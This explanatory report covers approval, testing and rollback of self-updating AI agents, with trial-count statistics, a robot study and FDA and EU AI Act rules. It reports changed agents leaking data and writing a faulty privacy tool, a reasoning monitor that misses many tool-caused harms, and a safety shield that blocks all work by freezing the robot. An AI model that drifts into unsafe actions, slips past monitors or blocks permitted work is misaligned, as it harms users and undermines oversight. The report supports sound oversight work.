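Across three models, the changed agents completed 47.2% of the safety-test tasks and the unchanged ones 35.7%. The changed agents also had safety failures in 316 of 720 tests, while the unchanged agents had none. That difference is partly due to how the test cases were chosen. A program rewrote each task up to five times, searching for a version in which the changed agent failed and its unchanged copy stayed safe. Over all the versions it tried, the changed agents failed 32% of the time (1,105 of 3,435) and the unchanged ones 24% (833 of 3,435).

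The smaller gap is better evidence of drift, but it doesn't estimate the gap in ordinary use, because the search still favoured tasks that exposed the changed agent's failures. Some of the failures are also debatable. In one, the changed agent put bank details in a note to a friend about dinner, but the user had asked it to include them.

The pairing shows that the updates as a whole caused the failures, but not which update was responsible. Das and colleagues point out that finding that update would require a comparison with an agent that lacks only the suspect item. An operator could make this comparison by deleting one stored rule at a time and repeating the failed task several times.

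Tools and skills led to failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to the agent's standing instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Such defects are also harder to detect from the agent's reasoning, since the agent can reason sensibly and then call a faulty tool. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught about nine in ten harmful outputs caused by instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by tools. It also flagged 11 of 113 safe outputs.

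### A procedure for accepting updates

Approvers can't examine an update that doesn't exist yet, so they have to approve a procedure for accepting updates. For the airline's agent, it could look like this:

1. **List the permitted changes.** The agent may store customers' seating preferences and new ways of explaining a rule. It may not edit the refund policy, the payment tools, the gate that checks its calls, or its own tests.
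2. **Fix the tests and limits before the update exists.** Otherwise, whoever wants to release it may be tempted to choose tests it passes. The limits should cover completed tasks as well as violations.
3. **Number and keep every version.** A version has to include everything that affects behaviour, so the weights, memory, tools and instructions belong in one package.
4. **Release in stages.** The new version might handle 1% of conversations for a few days while the old one handles the rest.
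5. **State the signs for rolling back.** One unauthorised refund might be enough, or a fall of two percentage points in completed requests. The procedure should name who can order the rollback, and an automatic trigger is safer if harm can build up overnight.

Rolling back a change doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has sent a customer's account number to a stranger, restoring the old version won't retrieve it. Testing therefore has to catch permanent harms before release, and the tests for them should be the strictest.

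A person can read a new memory entry or a short tool and compare it with the previous version. Retrained weights can't be read this way, so approvers have to judge them from behaviour. Even when a change is readable, a reviewer can miss some of its effects. "Always include the full reference numbers" may seem sensible to a reviewer thinking about insurance forms, who doesn't consider that it also applies to messages to friends.

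### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the airline will accept an update only if it can be 95% confident that the agent breaks a rule in at most 1% of conversations. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* independent conversations without a violation would be 0.99 to the power *n*. The airline needs this to be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.07$$

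Approving a persistent change requires 299 trials without a violation. Allowing one violation at the same confidence requires 473 trials, planned from the start. Adding trials after a failure until the numbers look acceptable would weaken the result.

Even good updates often fail a test that requires 299 trials without a violation. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. An airline that wants to avoid rejecting good updates needs a longer test that allows a few violations.

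Repeated submissions cause the opposite error. A version with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall chance of a mistake at 5%, the airline can limit each version's chance of passing to 0.25%, which requires 597 clean trials per version. It also needs fresh test conversations, because developers who learn why one version failed may tune the next one to the same questions.

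The trials must resemble real use and be independent of each other. The airline would learn little from three hundred rewordings of one cancellation request about how the agent handles baggage claims, or attackers looking for the rare request that works. The agent must also stay the same for all 299 trials. If it normally rewrites its memory after every conversation, the airline would have to collect those updates and test them as a batch.

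### Small losses that add up

As with the delivery robot's updates, small permitted losses can add up. If the airline's approved agent completes 90% of requests and each update is allowed to lose half a percentage point from the previous version, ten updates can bring it down to 85%. The airline can prevent this by adding a second limit, such as allowing no version to fall more than one point below the one it originally approved.

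Comparing with the original also takes fewer trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of half a percentage point, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the airline would need roughly 45,000 trials of each version. Detecting a loss of five points would take roughly 540 of each. The airline can therefore easily miss each small loss and still notice the total, provided it has kept the original working and runs both versions on current requests.

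Some gradual changes are intended. If the airline revises its refund policy, the original agent will fail the new tests, so the airline has to approve a new reference version. It should approve each new reference explicitly, and not let every accepted update become the reference automatically.

### Versions and rollback in a robot study

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured what such a procedure costs. Their simulated robot keeps its skills in separate modules, each a trained policy with a version number. The part that chooses between modules never changes, so any change in the robot's policy comes from a new module version. (A worse result could still be due to chance or to the surroundings.)

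In the main test, two robot arms had to insert a peg into a hole. The software retrained the modules for 13 rounds, and in three of these the researchers replaced the new version with one damaged by random noise. They did this in four training runs, which gave 12 damaged versions for each release rule.

| Release rule | Damaged versions released | Average loss of reward on release |
|---|---|---|
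| Accept a version only if its reward is within 10% of the current version's, over 30 test episodes each | 0 of 12 | None |
| Accept everything | 12 of 12 | 14.5% |
| Accept everything, but go back if reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds | 12 of 12, of which 9 reversed | 17.6% |

The test before release stopped every damaged version, but the researchers had chosen damage large enough to make this nearly certain. The rate at which it rejected undamaged versions is more informative. That rate averaged 22.5% over four runs (0%, 0%, 40% and 50%), and nobody knows how many of the rejected versions were improvements.

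Rollback raised no false alarms but missed three losses, all in the same run. They were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the 15% limit. Rollback also brought little benefit here, because the robot recovered in about one round with or without it. The next round of training usually repaired the damage, but an agent that doesn't keep training couldn't recover this way.

Both rules compare a version only with recent ones, so they can miss a slow decline. If every update reduced the reward by 7%, then, apart from random variation, the reward would never be more than about 13.5% below the median of the last three rounds, and neither rule would trigger.

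### When the code doesn't match its description

Qin and colleagues also compared their system's documentation with its code and reported the differences. The version register, release test and rollback ran in a separate program for experiments, not in the software that operates the robot. When that program restored an old version, it didn't reset each module's record of its own best reward, so the record could refer to a version no longer in use. Two of the three advertised learning methods never ran.

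The developers trained each of four modules on the whole task and used a clock to switch control between them, although the documentation said that each module handled one phase. After one module inserted the peg, the clock could switch control to another that pulled it out. With the same amount of training, a single policy reached an average peak success rate of 95.0%, compared with 3.3% for the four modules taking turns.

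The shield was worse because it prevented safety violations by stopping the robot. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace, and the shield replaced every action near that zone with no movement. This happened on 75% to 100% of steps, and the robot completed none of the six tasks. (Without the shield, it had succeeded on only one of them, 2% of the time.) The original evaluation missed this problem because it counted violations and blocked actions but not completed tasks, and the shield removed at least 98% of violations on five of the six tasks.

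Someone who approved this system from its documentation would have approved something that didn't exist. Approvers should therefore watch each safeguard work on the version that will go into use. They should test rollback by releasing a deliberately damaged version in a test environment and confirming that the old version is fully restored. If there is a shield, they should also run a task the robot is known to complete safely and check that it still can.

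### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

Medical regulators already approve some changes in advance. In the United States, makers of medical devices generally need new authorisation for a significant change, which is slow for software that improves with new data. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and, if the agency authorises the plan, make them without applying again. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that these plans can be authorised under all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance, de novo authorisation and premarket approval.

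The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024. The version now on its website, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the draft covered only machine learning, but the final guidance applies to all AI-enabled device software.

According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the planned modifications, sets out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their effects. For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The methods would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate, and the assessment would consider whether improving results on new scanners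 could worsen them on old ones. A retrained version that fell below that rate would be outside the plan, as would one that looked for tumours.

This is close to the procedure for the airline's agent, with the regulator reviewing the list of changes and the tests before any update exists. It works because a fracture detector performs one task and has a measurable error rate.

### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

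The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, don't count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the time of the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

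The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It also says that changes planned in advance should have been assessed, not just written down. Changing the intended purpose makes the system a new one that needs its own assessment. Changing the operating system or software architecture can do the same if it may affect compliance.

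The exception sets no standard for how precisely the provider must describe a change. "The system will adapt to user feedback" would cover almost anything, including the customer-service agent's refund habit. A useful description would give limits, such as which parameters may change and how far performance may fall. Under the Act, providers also carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses, whereas in the US the FDA authorises a manufacturer's plan.

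These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### General-purpose agents

Both schemes are designed for products with a stated purpose. A general-purpose assistant may book flights and edit contracts, and most of its uses fall outside both medical device regulation and the Act's high-risk category. For those uses, neither scheme requires anyone to approve updates in advance.

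Even where the rules apply, it isn't clear which changes count as learning. A new memory entry seems to fit the recital's description, since the agent adapts how it carries out a function. A tool the agent has written may give it a new function, and nobody can list in advance every tool it might write. The provider could limit what all such tools can do, for example by letting them read the calendar but not send messages. It remains open whether such limits are specific enough for new tools to count as changes "pre-determined by the provider".

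What counts as a version is also unclear when every customer's assistant has its own memory. If 10,000 customers means 10,000 versions, testing each one 299 times would take almost three million trials. The provider could instead test 299 randomly chosen assistants once each. If no assistant broke the rule, the provider could be 95% confident that the average violation rate across all the assistants was at most 1%. But that average would still allow 100 of the 10,000 assistants to break the rule every time.
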